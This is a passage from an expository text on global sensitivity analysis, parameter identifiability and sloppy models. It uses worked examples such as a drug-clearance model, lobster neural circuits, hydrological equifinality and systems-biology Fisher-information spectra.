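For a range of width 2, as in the example, one multiplies the right-hand side by 4. This gives upper limits of 0.30 for X₁ and 0.91 for X₂ and X₃, compared with true values of 0.25 and 0.75. Kucherenko and Song (2016), in *Derivative-based Global Sensitivity Measures and Their Link with Sobol' Sensitivity Indices*, show that this limit is about 22% too high whenever the output is linear in the input, and they derive another that is exact in that case.

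A limit near zero shows that an input is negligible, but a high limit does not show that it is important. A small, rapid ripple in the output has steep slopes but hardly any variance, so ranking inputs by their slopes can be misleading. Kucherenko and Iooss (2014), in *Derivative based global sensitivity measures*, warn that rankings by slope and by variance can be very different for highly nonlinear models. The main advantage of using slopes is that they can be quick to compute. If the program can compute its derivatives by working backwards from the output (the adjoint or reverse mode), finding all the derivatives at one setting takes at most four to six times as much computation as an ordinary run, however many inputs there are.

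Modellers can also treat a group of inputs as one. With a thousand inputs in twenty groups, the procedure above takes 22N runs instead of 1,002N, and modellers can drop any group with a total index near zero. Grouping X₂ with X₃ would give the pair a first-order index of 0.75, because their interaction would be inside the group. The index doesn't show which members of the group are responsible for its effect.

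When new runs aren't possible, one can sort the existing runs into bins by the value of Xᵢ. Xᵢ hardly varies within a narrow bin, so nearly all the output variance there comes from the other inputs. Dividing the average variance within the bins by the total variance and subtracting the result from 1 gives an estimate of the first-order index. The same runs can be used for every input, so the number of runs doesn't have to be a multiple of d.

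With many inputs, though, small errors accumulate. In *Scalable extensions to given-data Sobol' index estimators*, Portone, Debusschere and colleagues (2025) tried this on a function of 1,000 inputs whose first-order indices sum to 0.35. With 1,000 runs, the positive estimates summed to 4.37. Discarding every estimate too small to distinguish from noise reduced the sum to 0.18, so the filter also removed some real effects. With 100,000 runs, the filtered sum was 0.29. Estimating total indices from existing runs takes far more data, and Portone and colleagues estimated only first-order indices, which would miss X₂ and X₃ completely.

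The most popular way to reduce the number of model runs is to use a surrogate, or emulator, a fast approximation of the model. *A Review of Bayesian Surrogate Modeling for High-Dimensional Computer Simulations* (Collins, Huerta and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual steps. The modeller runs the real model at settings spread over the whole input space, fits the surrogate to the results and tests its predictions on runs left out of the fitting. If the predictions are poor, she adds runs or changes the surrogate. She then computes the indices from the surrogate, which she can run millions of times. Bayesian surrogates also estimate the uncertainty in their predictions, so each index comes with a range.

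*A Review and Comparison of Different Sensitivity Analysis Techniques in Practice* (Francom and Nachtsheim, 2025) compares several of these methods on a ten-input model of how metals resist deformation. It uses FAST as the reference, a method that estimates Sobol indices directly from model runs using a Fourier transform. The screening design in the first row varies all the inputs together in a balanced pattern and fits a quadratic formula to the results.

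| Method | Model runs | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Screening design | 25 | Input 6 largest, followed by input 3 and the interaction of the two |
| Morris | 44 | Inputs 6 and 3 influential and probably interacting; input 7 plays a role |
| Derivative-based limits | 200 | Inputs 4 and 8 negligible; the limit for input 6 is 1.6, which is no help |
| Surrogate | 1,000 | First-order and total indices match the reference |
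| FAST | 2,000,000 | Reference |

The 2,000-fold saving is impressive, but it came from an easy case, in which input 6 alone accounts for about 70% of the variance and the largest interaction for only 6%. Newman, Naha and colleagues (2025), in *Global sensitivity analysis workflows and rankings*, also found that different methods mostly ranked the inputs alike on three simulators. If interactions among hundreds of inputs dominate a model, a surrogate fitted to a thousand runs could easily miss some of those interactions. The indices would then be wrong for the model, even if they were accurate for the surrogate. *Global Sensitivity Analysis for Engineering Design Based on Individual Conditional Expectations* (2025) still describes the indices of high-dimensional models as difficult to estimate from few runs.

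### Limits of the indices

Even exact indices can mislead, because the derivation above assumes independent inputs and real inputs are often correlated, as height and weight are. Let Y = X₁ + X₂, where both inputs are normally distributed with the same variance and have a correlation of 0.8. Knowing either input removes 90% of the variance of Y, so each has a first-order index of 0.9. That leaves only 10% for the other input to explain, so each has a total index of 0.1. The total index is now smaller than the first-order index, and the variance no longer splits into separate shares.

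Francom and Nachtsheim recommend Shapley values for such cases. These come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its players. To compute them, one adds the inputs in every possible order, records how much more variance each explains when added, and averages over the orders. In the example, each input gets (0.9 + 0.1) / 2 = 0.5, and the shares again add up to 1. This is a reasonable way to divide credit, but it isn't evidence of mechanism. If the model were Y = X₁, with X₂ correlated as before, X₂ would get a share of 0.32 even though it isn't in the equation.

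The indices also depend on the ranges the modeller chooses for the inputs. If X₃ in the earlier example runs from 0 to 2 instead of from −1 to 1, the first-order index of X₂ rises from 0 to 0.69 and that of X₁ falls from 0.25 to 0.08, even though the equation is the same. Newman and colleagues found that the choice of ranges was particularly critical for all the methods they compared. There is often little evidence for the ranges, and Saltelli and colleagues warn that modellers may adjust them until the output looks acceptable.

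Variance may be the wrong thing to explain. A dyke designer cares about rare disasters, but an input that matters only in extreme floods may contribute little to the variance of the water level. Taking the logarithm of the output can also change the Sobol indices considerably. The delta index avoids this by measuring how far the whole distribution of the output shifts when one input is fixed. In Francom and Nachtsheim's comparison, switching to the delta index moved input 7 ahead of input 3 into second place and narrowed the gap between those two and input 6.

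Finally, an index measures how much an input matters, but not how it affects the output. If we replace 3X₂X₃ in the example with a term that equals 1 when X₂ and X₃ have the same sign and −1 when they don't, every Sobol index stays the same. Yet the first model multiplies two quantities, while the second only compares their signs. Plotting Y against X₂ and X₃ together would distinguish the two models, but someone who didn't already suspect that pair might have to search through many plots, since 1,000 inputs form 499,500 pairs.

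### Gradients and ablations in neural networks

Two common ways of studying neural networks are versions of the methods described at the start of this section. The gradient of a network's output with respect to an activation is a local sensitivity. Reverse-mode differentiation, also used in training, computes this gradient for all activations at once. Ablating one component while leaving the rest unchanged is a one-factor-at-a-time test.

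Gradients and ablation can both mislead about which variables matter. In one two-neuron network that computes XOR, the gradient with respect to the first input is 1 when the second input is 0 and −1 when it is 1. Neither value alone describes the first input's role, and their average of 0 wrongly suggests that it has no effect. Ablating redundant components one at a time can make each look unimportant because the others compensate, even if removing them all would change the output.

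Portone and colleagues used Sobol indices to study neural networks on chips that store weights as electrical conductances, with small random errors. They wanted to know which weights most need precise storage. One of their networks sorts photographs into ten classes and has 174,128 weights. The errors reduced its accuracy from 88.9% to about 68%. After 750,000 simulated runs, 1,205 weights had first-order indices that could be distinguished from noise, and these indices summed to only 0.28. Portone and colleagues think that interactions between weights probably account for much of the rest of the variance. Total indices would have measured the interactions' contribution, but the simulator could only draw random errors for all the weights together, so they couldn't change one weight and hold the others fixed.

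## Can measurements determine a model's parameters?

Sensitivity analysis measures how much each of a model's inputs affects its output. Researchers often have the opposite problem, where they have measured the output and want to work out the model's parameters, the constants in its equations, such as the rate at which the liver breaks down a drug. A fitting program will nearly always return a best value for each parameter, but very different values may fit just as well.

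Parameters are structurally identifiable if perfect, unlimited data of a given kind would determine them uniquely. They are practically identifiable if the finite, noisy data available determine them within useful bounds.

### Four parameters and one curve

Suppose a doctor injects a patient with a drug and follows it with an instrument that responds to the amount in the blood. Let A be the amount at the start, in milligrams, and B the instrument's reading per milligram. The kidneys remove the drug at a rate k₁ and the liver at a rate k₂, so the reading after t hours is

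y(t) = A·B·exp(−(k₁ + k₂)t).

Taking logarithms gives

ln y(t) = ln(A·B) − (k₁ + k₂)t,

which is a straight line in t. Its height at t = 0 gives A·B and its slope gives k₁ + k₂. A straight line has no other properties to measure, so even perfect readings at every instant would give only these two numbers. If the reading starts at 20 and decays at a rate of 0.4 per hour, each of these rows fits exactly:

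| A | B | k₁ | k₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| 5 | 4 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| 20 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

The doctor needs different kinds of measurement, because a better instrument or more patients wouldn't help. Testing the instrument on a known amount of the drug gives B, and therefore A. To separate k₁ from k₂, she can collect the patient's urine until the drug is gone and measure it with the same instrument. If the kidneys pass the drug unchanged, the urine contains a share k₁/(k₁ + k₂) of the total, so the instrument would read 15 for the first row, 5 for the second and 10 for the third. Adding these two measurements determines all four parameters.

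Preston, Wilkinson and colleagues (2025) give the general definition in *Think before you fit*, a guide for systems biologists. If f(t, θ) is the output that a set of parameters θ would produce at time t, the model is structurally globally identifiable at θ* when no other permitted θ gives f(t, θ) = f(t, θ*) at all times. It is locally identifiable when no other θ close to θ* gives the same output, although a distant one might. Because the definition refers to a particular output, measuring something else can change whether the model is identifiable. *A Tutorial on Symbolic Structural Identifiability Analysis of ODE Models in Julia* (2026) lists, among common mistakes, applying a textbook result to a model with different measurements.

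### When ambiguity is harmless

*The Geometry of Sloppiness* (Dufresne, Harrington and Raman, 2018) groups parameter sets that produce the same perfect data into equivalence classes. If every class has one member, perfect data determine the parameters uniquely. For example, two exact points on a straight line determine its height and slope.

Now take a sum of two decays, exp(−at) + exp(−bt), and write x for exp(−a) and y for exp(−b). Exact readings at t = 1 and t = 2 give x + y and x² + y². Squaring the first and subtracting the second gives 2xy. The sum and product of two numbers determine them except for their order, so the equivalence class is {(a, b), (b, a)}.

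If a and b are the decay rates of two unnamed substances in a mixture, the researcher knows both rates and can choose which to call a. Requiring a to be the larger removes the ambiguity. Swapping two neurons in a neural network, along with all their connections, is harmless in the same way.

But swapping k₁ and k₂ in the drug example matters, because one rate belongs to the kidneys and the other to the liver. A doctor whose patient has kidney disease needs to know which is which. Parameters are truly ambiguous when members of the same equivalence class imply different things about the world, which can happen even if the class has only two members.

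### Finding ambiguities with algebra

It is easy to spot that A and B appear only as a product. In larger models, researchers need a systematic search. One method looks for symmetries, which are changes to the parameters and the unmeasured variables that leave the measured output the same. Dufresne and colleagues analyse a model that could describe a prey species x₁ and a predator x₂, where a prime means the rate of change:

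x₁′ = p₁x₁ − p₂x₁x₂

x₂′ = p₃x₂(1 − p₄x₂) + p₅x₁x₂.

Suppose ecologists can count only the prey. If there were twice as many predators, and p₂ and p₄ were half as large, the prey numbers would be the same. The prey data therefore can't determine p₂ or p₄ separately.

Finding one symmetry doesn't rule out others. Algebraic methods settle this by eliminating whatever nobody measured. Let v = x₁′/x₁, the growth rate per head of prey, which the ecologists can calculate from their counts. The first equation gives x₂ = (p₁ − v)/p₂. Substituting this into the second gives

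v′ = (v − p₁)(p₃ + p₅x₁ − r(p₁ − v)), where r = p₃p₄/p₂.

Apart from the parameters, every quantity in this equation is known from the prey counts. If the counts are perfect and sufficiently varied, they determine p₁, p₃, p₅ and r, and thus the ratio p₄/p₂, but nothing more. An exact count of the predators at any one time would also determine p₂ and p₄.

A third test uses sensitivities, the derivatives of the output with respect to each parameter. In the drug example, the derivative of y is y/A with respect to A, y/B with respect to B, and −ty with respect to either rate. None of these is zero, so a sensitivity analysis would show that all four parameters affect y. But the effects of A and B have the same shape over time, so a change in one can cancel a change in the other, and the same is true of k₁ and k₂. Because there are only two independent shapes, the data determine only two combinations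 of the parameters. Preston and colleagues likewise note that a non-zero Sobol index suggests a parameter may be identifiable but doesn't guarantee it.

Software can now carry out many of these checks, although they can be demanding even for fairly simple models.

### Profile likelihood

Practical identifiability concerns whether finite, noisy data can determine a model's parameters precisely enough. It has no agreed definition, as Evangelou, Stankovic and colleagues (2024) note in *Comparing analytic and data-driven approaches to parameter identifiability*, partly because the precision needed depends on the use. Researchers often assess it with the profile likelihood, which shows how much worse the fit becomes as one parameter moves away from its best value.

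Suppose the doctor now wants only the total rate k = k₁ + k₂, which perfect data would determine. She takes one reading at the moment of injection and another later. Each has a random, bell-curve error with a standard deviation of 1 unit. To find the profile of k, she can:

1. Fit k and the starting height C = A·B together, and record the misfit. This is the sum of the squared differences between the readings and the curve, divided by the variance of the error.
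2. Fix k at a different value and refit C.
3. Record how much the misfit has risen.
4. Repeat for many values of k and plot the results.
5. Keep every value of k for which the rise is below 3.84. These values form an approximate 95% confidence interval.

The profile log-likelihood is minus half the misfit, apart from a constant, so a valley in the misfit is a peak in the profile log-likelihood. The refitting in step 2 is essential because a change in C can partly make up for a change in k. If she left C at its best value, k would look better known than it is.

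Suppose the true rate is 0.4 per hour and both readings happen to fall exactly on the true curve. The interval for k then depends on when she takes the second reading:

| Second reading | Interval for k, per hour |
|---|---|
| After 6 minutes | 0 to 1.8 |
| After 3 hours | 0.30 to 0.53 |
| After 24 hours | 0.10 upwards, with no upper limit |

After 6 minutes the reading has fallen by only 0.8, less than the typical error, so she can't tell whether the drug is leaving the blood. After 24 hours almost no drug is left, which any fast enough rate would explain. The misfit rises steeply for low values of k but stays below the threshold for all high ones. This one-sided flat profile means k is practically non-identifiable from these readings, although it is structurally identifiable.

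A completely flat profile suggests a structural problem. For example, whatever value the doctor gives A, she can refit B and get the same misfit. With the 3-hour data, the profile of k₁ is flat from 0 to 0.4, because k₂ can compensate. It then rises, because k₂ can't be negative, and crosses the threshold at 0.53. So the data put an upper limit on k₁ but can't determine its value.

On a plot, it can be hard to tell a completely flat profile from a nearly flat one. *Oxygen, Angiogenesis, Cancer and Immune Interplay in Breast Tumor Micro-Environment* (2024) reports profiles for a tumour model fitted separately to three mice, with each parameter varied from zero to twice its estimated value. For one mouse, 41 profiles never reached the threshold, and 31 of them looked flat. For each of the other two, 35 never reached it, but only 12 or 13 looked flat. The equations were the same for all three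 mice, so a structural problem that affects every parameter value can't explain the difference.

A quicker method uses the Fisher information matrix, which combines the sensitivities at the best fit into an estimate of each parameter's uncertainty. Wieland, Hauber and colleagues (2021), in *On structural and practical identifiability*, argue that it has severe shortcomings and recommend profiles instead. For the 24-hour reading, for example, the Fisher matrix gives k as 0.4 plus or minus 60, even though the data rule out everything below 0.10. Profiles take much more computing time, though, because each point on each one requires a new fit. This becomes a serious problem for slow models with many parameters.

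The most direct check is to choose some parameter values, simulate data from the model with realistic noise and timing, and try to recover the values from those data alone. Preston and colleagues recommend repeating this for many different values when a team plans to fit many future datasets. A failure doesn't show whether the data or the fitting algorithm caused it, but either way the team shouldn't trust the same procedure on real data.

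### Answers that depend on the parameters

In a linear model, the sensitivities are the same everywhere, so identifiability doesn't depend on the parameters' true values. In a nonlinear model it can. Preston and colleagues give the example f(θ) = 1 + 1/θ. Doubling θ from 1 to 2 lowers the output from 2 to 1.5, which is easy to detect. Doubling it from 100 to 200 lowers the output from 1.01 to 1.005, which most instruments would miss. (If one only wants to predict f, this may not matter.)

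Even structural identifiability can depend on the parameters' true values. In an example from Dufresne and colleagues, someone picks one of two biased coins, tosses it four times and reports the number of heads. Perfect data would give the exact probability of each number of heads. If both coins sometimes get picked and their biases differ, these probabilities determine both biases and the chance of picking each coin, except for which coin is labelled first. If the biases are equal, the data contain no information about which coin gets picked more often.

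Experiments can be hard to design because the best one may depend on the unknown parameter. Taking the second blood reading after 3 hours works well for a drug that leaves at 0.4 per hour. But if the true rate were 4 per hour, almost none of the drug would be left by then, and the doctor could conclude only that the rate is above about 0.8. She therefore needs a rough estimate first, which she can improve in stages. The effort is worthwhile because, when the rate is 0.4, she would have to repeat the 6-minute experiment about 150 times to learn as much as she would from one 3-hour experiment.

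Besides better timing, Preston and colleagues suggest measuring more of the system's variables, disturbing the system so that it enters a more sensitive range, or simplifying the model. Modellers can also fix a parameter at a reference value or add a penalty for unlikely values. *A Systematic Computational Framework for Practical Identifiability Analysis in Mathematical Models* (2025) uses a suitable penalty to make all of a model's parameters practically identifiable during fitting. But the added precision comes from the penalty, not the data. If the doctor assumes that B is 2 and it is really 4, her estimate of A will be precise but twice the true value.

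### Twenty million lobster circuits

Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004) tested how far a neural circuit's activity determines its parameters. They modelled the pyloric rhythm, a repeating three-part pattern produced by a small group of neurons in the lobster's stomach nervous system. Their model had three cells joined by seven synapses. They used five versions of two of the cells and six of the third. They gave each synapse five or six possible strengths, from no connection to one strong enough to override the receiving cell. They simulated all 20,250,000 combinations (5⁶ × 6⁴), which took several months on a cluster of computers.

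In about 20% of the circuits, the cells fired in the right order. Prinz and colleagues then compared 15 features of the rhythm, such as its period and the length of each burst, with recordings from 99 lobsters. They kept the circuits that were within two standard deviations of the lobsters' average on every feature. This left 452,516 circuits, or 2.2% of the total.

The surviving circuits included all 150 combinations of cell versions, and six of the seven synapses still ranged from absent to maximum strength. The seventh, from the LP cell to the PY cell, was stronger than 3 nanosiemens (a unit of electrical conductance) in only 0.1% of these circuits. So the rhythm tightly limits the strength of one synapse but limits each of the others much less. It may still limit their combinations, since a strong synapse in one place may require a weak one elsewhere.

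Two standard deviations is a generous margin, allowing periods from 0.95 to 2.07 seconds. Prinz and colleagues therefore also picked three circuits, with fast, medium and slow rhythms, and searched for others that matched each one to within 10% on all 15 features. They found groups of 534, 633 and 207 circuits, and most synapse strengths in these groups still covered the full range. *When can neuronal activity-dependent homeostatic plasticity maintain circuit-level properties?* reports a similar result in another model of this rhythm, where 7 of the 15 parameters covered more than 94% of their permitted range even among circuits with similar timing.

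This is strong evidence that the 15 features don't determine the parameters, but it doesn't establish structural non-identifiability. Complete voltage recordings contain much more information than 15 summary numbers, and perfect recordings might distinguish every circuit in the database. Prinz and colleagues also suggest that requiring a circuit to respond correctly to neuromodulators, chemicals that alter the rhythm, could rule out more circuits.

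A simulated circuit can work without any animal using it, so the simulations alone don't show that real lobsters differ this much. Prinz and colleagues cite measurements in which the same neuron's conductances varied severalfold between animals. In *Models wagging the dog*, Nowotny, Szucs and colleagues challenge the conclusion that real circuits vary so widely and question whether databases of models are suitable for testing it.

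### Many models of one river

The methods described so far assume that the model's equations are correct. Preston and colleagues warn that if they aren't, the parameter estimates will be biased because they compensate for the errors in the equations. Hydrologists can rarely avoid this problem. Their models calculate river flow from rainfall, using parameters for processes such as storage and drainage in the soil, and they often have little to compare the models with except the flow at one point.

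To look beyond the single best fit, hydrologists choose a plausible range for each parameter, draw many parameter sets at random, run the model with each, and keep the sets that match the measurements acceptably well. *A manifesto for the equifinality thesis* (Beven, 2005) reports that, for any reasonably complex model, this usually turns up acceptable sets far from the best one, and that the best one changes with the period of data. Beven calls this equifinality. He stresses that the acceptable models can differ in their hypotheses about how the river basin works, so the problem involves more than imprecise parameters.

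Critics object that the acceptance criteria are subjective. If they are loose enough, many models will pass regardless of the data. In one early case, researchers found no clear boundary between good and bad models and accepted the top 30%. A formal statistical analysis separates models far more sharply. If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve, the likelihood of a parameter set is roughly proportional to its error variance raised to the power −T/2, where T is the number of measurements. With ten years of daily flows, a set with an error variance just 1% above the best would have a likelihood about 77 million times lower.

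Beven replies that such confidence depends on assuming that the model is correct and that its errors behave like simple measurement errors. In practice, the errors change with conditions and depend on each other. For example, models often predict too little flow when rain returns after a dry period. If the fitting procedure can adjust the rainfall data, it may raise the rainfall then and lower it in later storms to compensate. A 1% advantage gained this way is hardly evidence that one parameter set is better than another.

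But he agrees that the criteria need a justification. He proposes setting limits for each measurement according to its likely error, including any mismatch between what the instrument measures and what the model predicts. A soil probe may cover a few centimetres, while the model predicts an average over several metres. He thinks researchers should reject every model that falls outside the limits, even if none remain, and that anyone who wants wider limits has to argue for them openly. *On hypothesis testing in hydrology* (2018) adds that researchers should set the limits before running any simulations.

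Limits of this kind can be strict. Beven recounts that the geophysicist Press tested five million models of the Earth's interior against the planet's vibrations, mass and moment of inertia, and the travel times of seismic waves. Only six passed, and he discarded three of those as implausible. In a test of a hydrological model, every parameter set failed 10 of the 13 limits.

The critics are right that loose criteria can produce equifinality, but stricter criteria don't necessarily single out the correct model. They may reject every model, which at least shows that something is wrong with the equations or the data. And no criterion could separate A from B using blood readings alone. *Causal models as multiple working hypotheses about environmental processes* (2012) therefore calls for critical experiments to distinguish between the competing models. Such experiments are hard to do in a river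 basin. Beven expects to learn more from measuring water chemistry, or from measuring at several places in the basin, than from further statistics on the same flow record. Yet he reports that measurements from several places have so far done disappointingly little to reduce equifinality in models of rainfall and river flow.

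## Can a model predict well when its parameters are unknown?

A doctor who knows only the first blood reading and the total rate at which a drug leaves the blood can predict every later reading, even though she can't tell how much of that rate is due to the kidneys and how much to the liver. Similarly, many large models make some accurate predictions even though the data leave nearly every parameter uncertain.

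A model can predict well with unknown parameters when its predictions depend mainly on a few combinations of parameters that the data determine well. Modellers call a combination stiff if changing it alters the predictions a lot, and sloppy if changing it hardly alters them. A sloppy model has combinations ranging from very stiff to very sloppy, usually with no clear gap between the two.

### Measuring stiffness

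Take again the mixture of two decaying substances, now with rates θ₁ and θ₂. An instrument measures only their total:

y(t) = exp(−θ₁t) + exp(−θ₂t).

The true rates are 1 and 1.2 per hour, and a researcher takes readings after 1, 2 and 3 hours. The first row below gives the true values, and the other two give possible alternatives:

| θ₁ | θ₂ | y(1) | y(2) | y(3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.2 | 0.669 | 0.226 | 0.077 |
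| 1.1 | 1.3 | 0.605 | 0.185 | 0.057 |
| 1.1 | 1.1 | 0.666 | 0.222 | 0.074 |

Raising the sum of the rates by 0.2 lowers the first reading by 0.064. Shrinking their difference by 0.2 changes no reading by more than 0.005. If the readings have a typical error of 0.01, the researcher can rule out the second row but not the third.

The Fisher information matrix measures how sensitive the predictions are to parameter changes in every direction. For a least-squares fit, it is computed from the Jacobian J, a table of sensitivities (derivatives) with a row for each measurement and a column for each parameter. Here the rows are (−0.368, −0.301), (−0.271, −0.181) and (−0.149, −0.082). The two columns have nearly the same shape, so a rise in one rate can largely cancel the effect of a fall in the other.

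If the measurement errors are independent with a standard deviation of 1, the Fisher information matrix is JᵀJ, the Jacobian transposed times the Jacobian. (For a standard deviation of σ, one divides by σ².) In the example it has 0.231 and 0.130 on the diagonal and 0.172 in the other two places. After a small change Δ in the parameters, the squared changes in the predictions add up to ΔᵀJᵀJΔ. The eigenvectors of JᵀJ are combinations of parameters at right angles to each other, and each eigenvalue λ gives the size of this sum for a step of length 1 in that direction. A large eigenvalue therefore means a stiff combination and a small one means a sloppy combination. The data determine each combination to within about σ/√λ:

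| Combination | Eigenvalue of JᵀJ | Typical error when σ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8θ₁ + 0.6θ₂ | 0.360 | 0.017 |
| 0.6θ₁ − 0.8θ₂ | 0.00128 | 0.28 |

The eigenvalues differ by a factor of about 280, so the errors differ by the square root of that, about 17. The readings therefore determine roughly the sum of the rates and constrain their difference only weakly.

### Seventeen models of cells

*Universally Sloppy Parameter Sensitivities in Systems Biology Models* (Gutenkunst, Waterfall and colleagues, 2007) reports these eigenvalues for 17 published models of processes such as daily rhythms, metabolism and signalling. The models had from about ten to more than 200 parameters. In all but one, the largest eigenvalue was over a million times the smallest. The eigenvalues were spread fairly evenly on a logarithmic scale, so no clear cutoff separated the important parameter combinations from the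 rest. Most combinations also mixed many parameters.

Better data of the same kind would often leave many parameters uncertain. Gutenkunst and colleagues calculated how precisely the parameters could be estimated if biologists could follow every substance in each model, with 100 data points per parameter and errors of 10%. In most of the models, the estimates of many parameters would still have an upper limit more than twice the lower limit.

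One of the 17 models describes how rat cells respond to growth factors. Its builders had fitted 48 parameters to 68 data points, and every parameter's 95% interval spanned more than a factor of 50. Even so, the model gave a narrow range for how the activity of one protein, ERK, would change over time if part of the network were blocked. Experiments confirmed some of the model's predictions of this kind.

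Gutenkunst and colleagues then asked how accurately biologists would have to measure each parameter separately to predict ERK about as precisely as the original fit did. They would need all 24 parameters involved in the prediction to within 25%. For about 18 of the 24, knowing that one parameter only to within a factor of 1,000 could make the prediction useless, even if the other 23 were measured to within 25%. The original fit did better with much vaguer parameters because their errors were linked. When one parameter was too high, others compensated, which kept the stiff combinations close to their correct values. Errors in separate measurements are unrelated, so they would not compensate for each other in this way.

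Such spectra also occur outside biology. *Sloppiness and Emergent Theories in Physics, Biology, and Beyond* (Transtrum, Machta and colleagues, 2015) lists models of particle accelerators, insect flight and the forces between atoms. Evangelou and colleagues found eigenvalues spanning about 11 orders of magnitude in an electricity generator model with only 11 parameters.

### The ribbon of possible predictions

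Geometry helps to explain the pattern. In the two-substance example, each pair of rates gives three predictions, which are the coordinates of a point in three-dimensional space. The points for all possible pairs form a curved surface, which Quinn, Abbott and colleagues (2021) draw for this model in *Information geometry of multiparameter models*. The farther apart two points are along the surface, measured in units of the measurement error, the easier it is to tell their parameter sets apart using data.

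The surface is much longer in some directions than in others. The first reading can be anything from 0 to 2, but if it is 0.669, the second must lie between 0.224 and 0.448, and the two together determine the third. In models with more parameters, this narrowing continues through many dimensions. The set of possible predictions is then like a ribbon, which is long, narrow and very thin, but it has many more widths, each smaller than the last by a similar factor.

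Smoothness is one reason for this shape. If a curve can't wiggle much, a few known points leave little room for it to vary between them. Quinn and colleagues review proofs that smooth enough predictions produce a ribbon in least-squares models. Smoothness also explains how a model with poorly known parameters can predict well, since many of its predictions fill gaps between measurements.

The ribbon has edges because parameters can become equal, or go to zero or infinity, without making the predictions infinite. Each edge is a model with one fewer parameter. In the example, the true second reading of 0.226 is 0.002 from the edge at 0.224, where the two rates are equal and the model becomes y(t) = 2exp(−θt). With θ = 1.093, this simpler model matches all three readings to within 0.002, which is much less than the measurement error.

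The manifold boundary approximation method, which Transtrum and colleagues describe, uses these edges to simplify large models:

1. Find the sloppiest combination from the Fisher information matrix.
2. Set off in that direction and follow the straightest possible path along the surface of predictions until it reaches an edge.
3. Note which parameters have reached a limit there, and rewrite the equations in that limit with one parameter fewer.
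4. Fit the new model to the behaviour of the old one, and repeat until the model is simple enough.

Many reactions in the growth-factor model have the rate kAB/(K + A), where A and B are the amounts of two proteins. If k and K both go to infinity while their ratio stays fixed, the rate becomes (k/K)AB, and one parameter replaces two. Steps like this reduced the model from 48 parameters and 29 equations to 12 parameters and 6 equations. The smaller model fits the same data and makes the same predictions. One of its 12 parameters combines seven of the original ones, so the smaller model also shows which details of the cell matter only in combination.

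A reduced model is only reliable for the outputs used to derive it. Evangelou and colleagues cut their generator model from 11 parameters to 6. The reduced model had average errors of a few percent in four of its six variables and errors of up to about 10% in the other two. They looked only at the period from 3 to 5 seconds after a disturbance. Two of the removed parameters govern fast changes, which could matter earlier.

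### Is this why simple theories work?

Transtrum and colleagues go further and argue that sloppiness is the underlying reason people can understand a complicated world at all. If a system's behaviour depends on only a few stiff combinations of parameters, a theory that gets those right will work even if it omits nearly everything else.

Their best example is diffusion. Suppose two kinds of particle move in random steps, with different rules for how far and in which direction they jump. After one step, the two clouds of particles have different shapes. But if the rules have the same average step and the same spread, the clouds become indistinguishable after many steps, because many random steps add up to a bell curve whatever the other details of the rules. The average and the spread remain stiff while everything else about the rules becomes sloppy. Someone who wants to know how fast ink spreads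 in water can therefore measure the diffusion rate directly, without knowing the properties of water molecules.

The claim is convincing for diffusion, where the mathematics shows which details stop mattering and why. It is more speculative for cells or economies. The spectra come from models that people wrote, and a real cell may not have the same spectra. Transtrum and colleagues also suggest that scientists may choose to study subjects where they can see simple patterns, and that evolution might favour simplicity, since a cell in which hundreds of parameters each controlled something different and important would be hard to evolve. Evangelou and colleagues, who include Transtrum, wrote in 2024 that the reason sloppiness is so common "remains an open question".

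Even if the claim is right, it gives little support to mechanistic explanations. Transtrum and colleagues note that a model in which heat hops from place to place gives the correct equation for heat flow, even though heat doesn't move that way. Gutenkunst and colleagues note that one pathway in a model may represent two parallel pathways in a real cell if its parameters are suitably adjusted. When many mechanisms lead to the same stiff combinations, a successful prediction can't show which one is operating.

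### Disputes over what sloppiness shows

One objection is that the eigenvalues depend on how the modeller writes the parameters. If the modeller records θ₂ per minute instead of per hour, the ratio of the eigenvalues in the two-substance example rises from 280 to about 132,000, although no prediction changes. With the logarithms of the rates, which Gutenkunst and colleagues used, the ratio is 261 in either unit, but other ways of rewriting the parameters can still produce almost any ratio. Dufresne and colleagues therefore define sloppiness by comparing two distances, one based on how well noisy data separate two parameter sets and the other chosen by the modeller.

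Because of this objection, we can't conclude much from a single ratio, but the objection doesn't apply to the ribbon, whose widths are distances between predictions. Gutenkunst and colleagues also argue that a cell's reaction rates aren't an arbitrary choice of parameters, since both experiments and evolution act on them.

Sloppiness is different from non-identifiability, and confusing the two is a more serious mistake. Sloppiness depends on the ratio between eigenvalues, while practical identifiability depends on whether each eigenvalue is large enough compared with the noise. With an instrument 100 times as precise, the ratio in the example would still be 280, but the error in the sloppy combination would fall from 0.28 to about 0.003. *Sloppy models can be identifiable* (Chis, Banga and Balsa-Canto, 2014) examined six sloppy models, including the growth-factor model, and found that all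 six were structurally identifiable, at least locally.

Different experiments can also make a sloppy combination stiff. Hagen, White and Tidor (2013), in *Convergence in parameters and predictions using computational experimental design*, tested this on the growth-factor model, using computer simulations in place of real cells. They started without knowing the parameters, fitted the model to one ordinary experiment, and used the fit to choose the most informative of 150,475 possible next experiments. These varied the doses of growth factor and raised or lowered the amounts of up to three proteins 100-fold. After six such rounds, on average only two of the 48 parameters were wrong by more than 10%, and none by more than 30%. The model also predicted untested conditions accurately. This required far more data than the original 68 readings. Each experiment measured all 32 substances at 100 time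 points, for a total of 22,400 readings.

Hagen and colleagues generated their data from the same equations that they fitted. White, Tolman and colleagues (2016), in *The Limitations of Model-Based Experimental Design and Parameter Estimation in Sloppy Systems*, studied equations that were slightly wrong. They simulated data from a more detailed version of the growth-factor model with 70 parameters, then fitted the 48-parameter version to five experiments that another team had designed to determine its parameters. They chose the detailed model's parameters so that the simpler formula for each reaction should have been accurate to within 10%. With 7,000 data points, a correct model would have had a misfit of about 7,000, but the misfit was never below 96,000. The parameters still looked fairly precise, with errors of less than 40%, but the model could no longer predict accurately.

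Something similar happened with real data on how gut cells survive radiation. White and colleagues' model of DNA repair fitted 19 experiments reasonably well. When they added experiments chosen to determine its parameters, the estimated error in the model rose from 0.76 to 2.0 times the measurement noise.

The two results are compatible. Well-chosen experiments can determine the parameters of a sloppy model if its equations are right. If the equations are wrong, the same experiments can make details that the modeller had safely ignored important. The model then predicts less well, but its errors are useful for explanation because they reveal that a mechanism is missing. A good fit from a sloppy model is therefore weak evidence that the mechanism is complete.

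### Which predictions to trust

A prediction is well supported when it depends only on parameter combinations that the data have determined. To check this, a modeller can collect many parameter sets that fit the data and make the prediction with each. Gutenkunst and colleagues consider a prediction from the best fit alone to be of little value.

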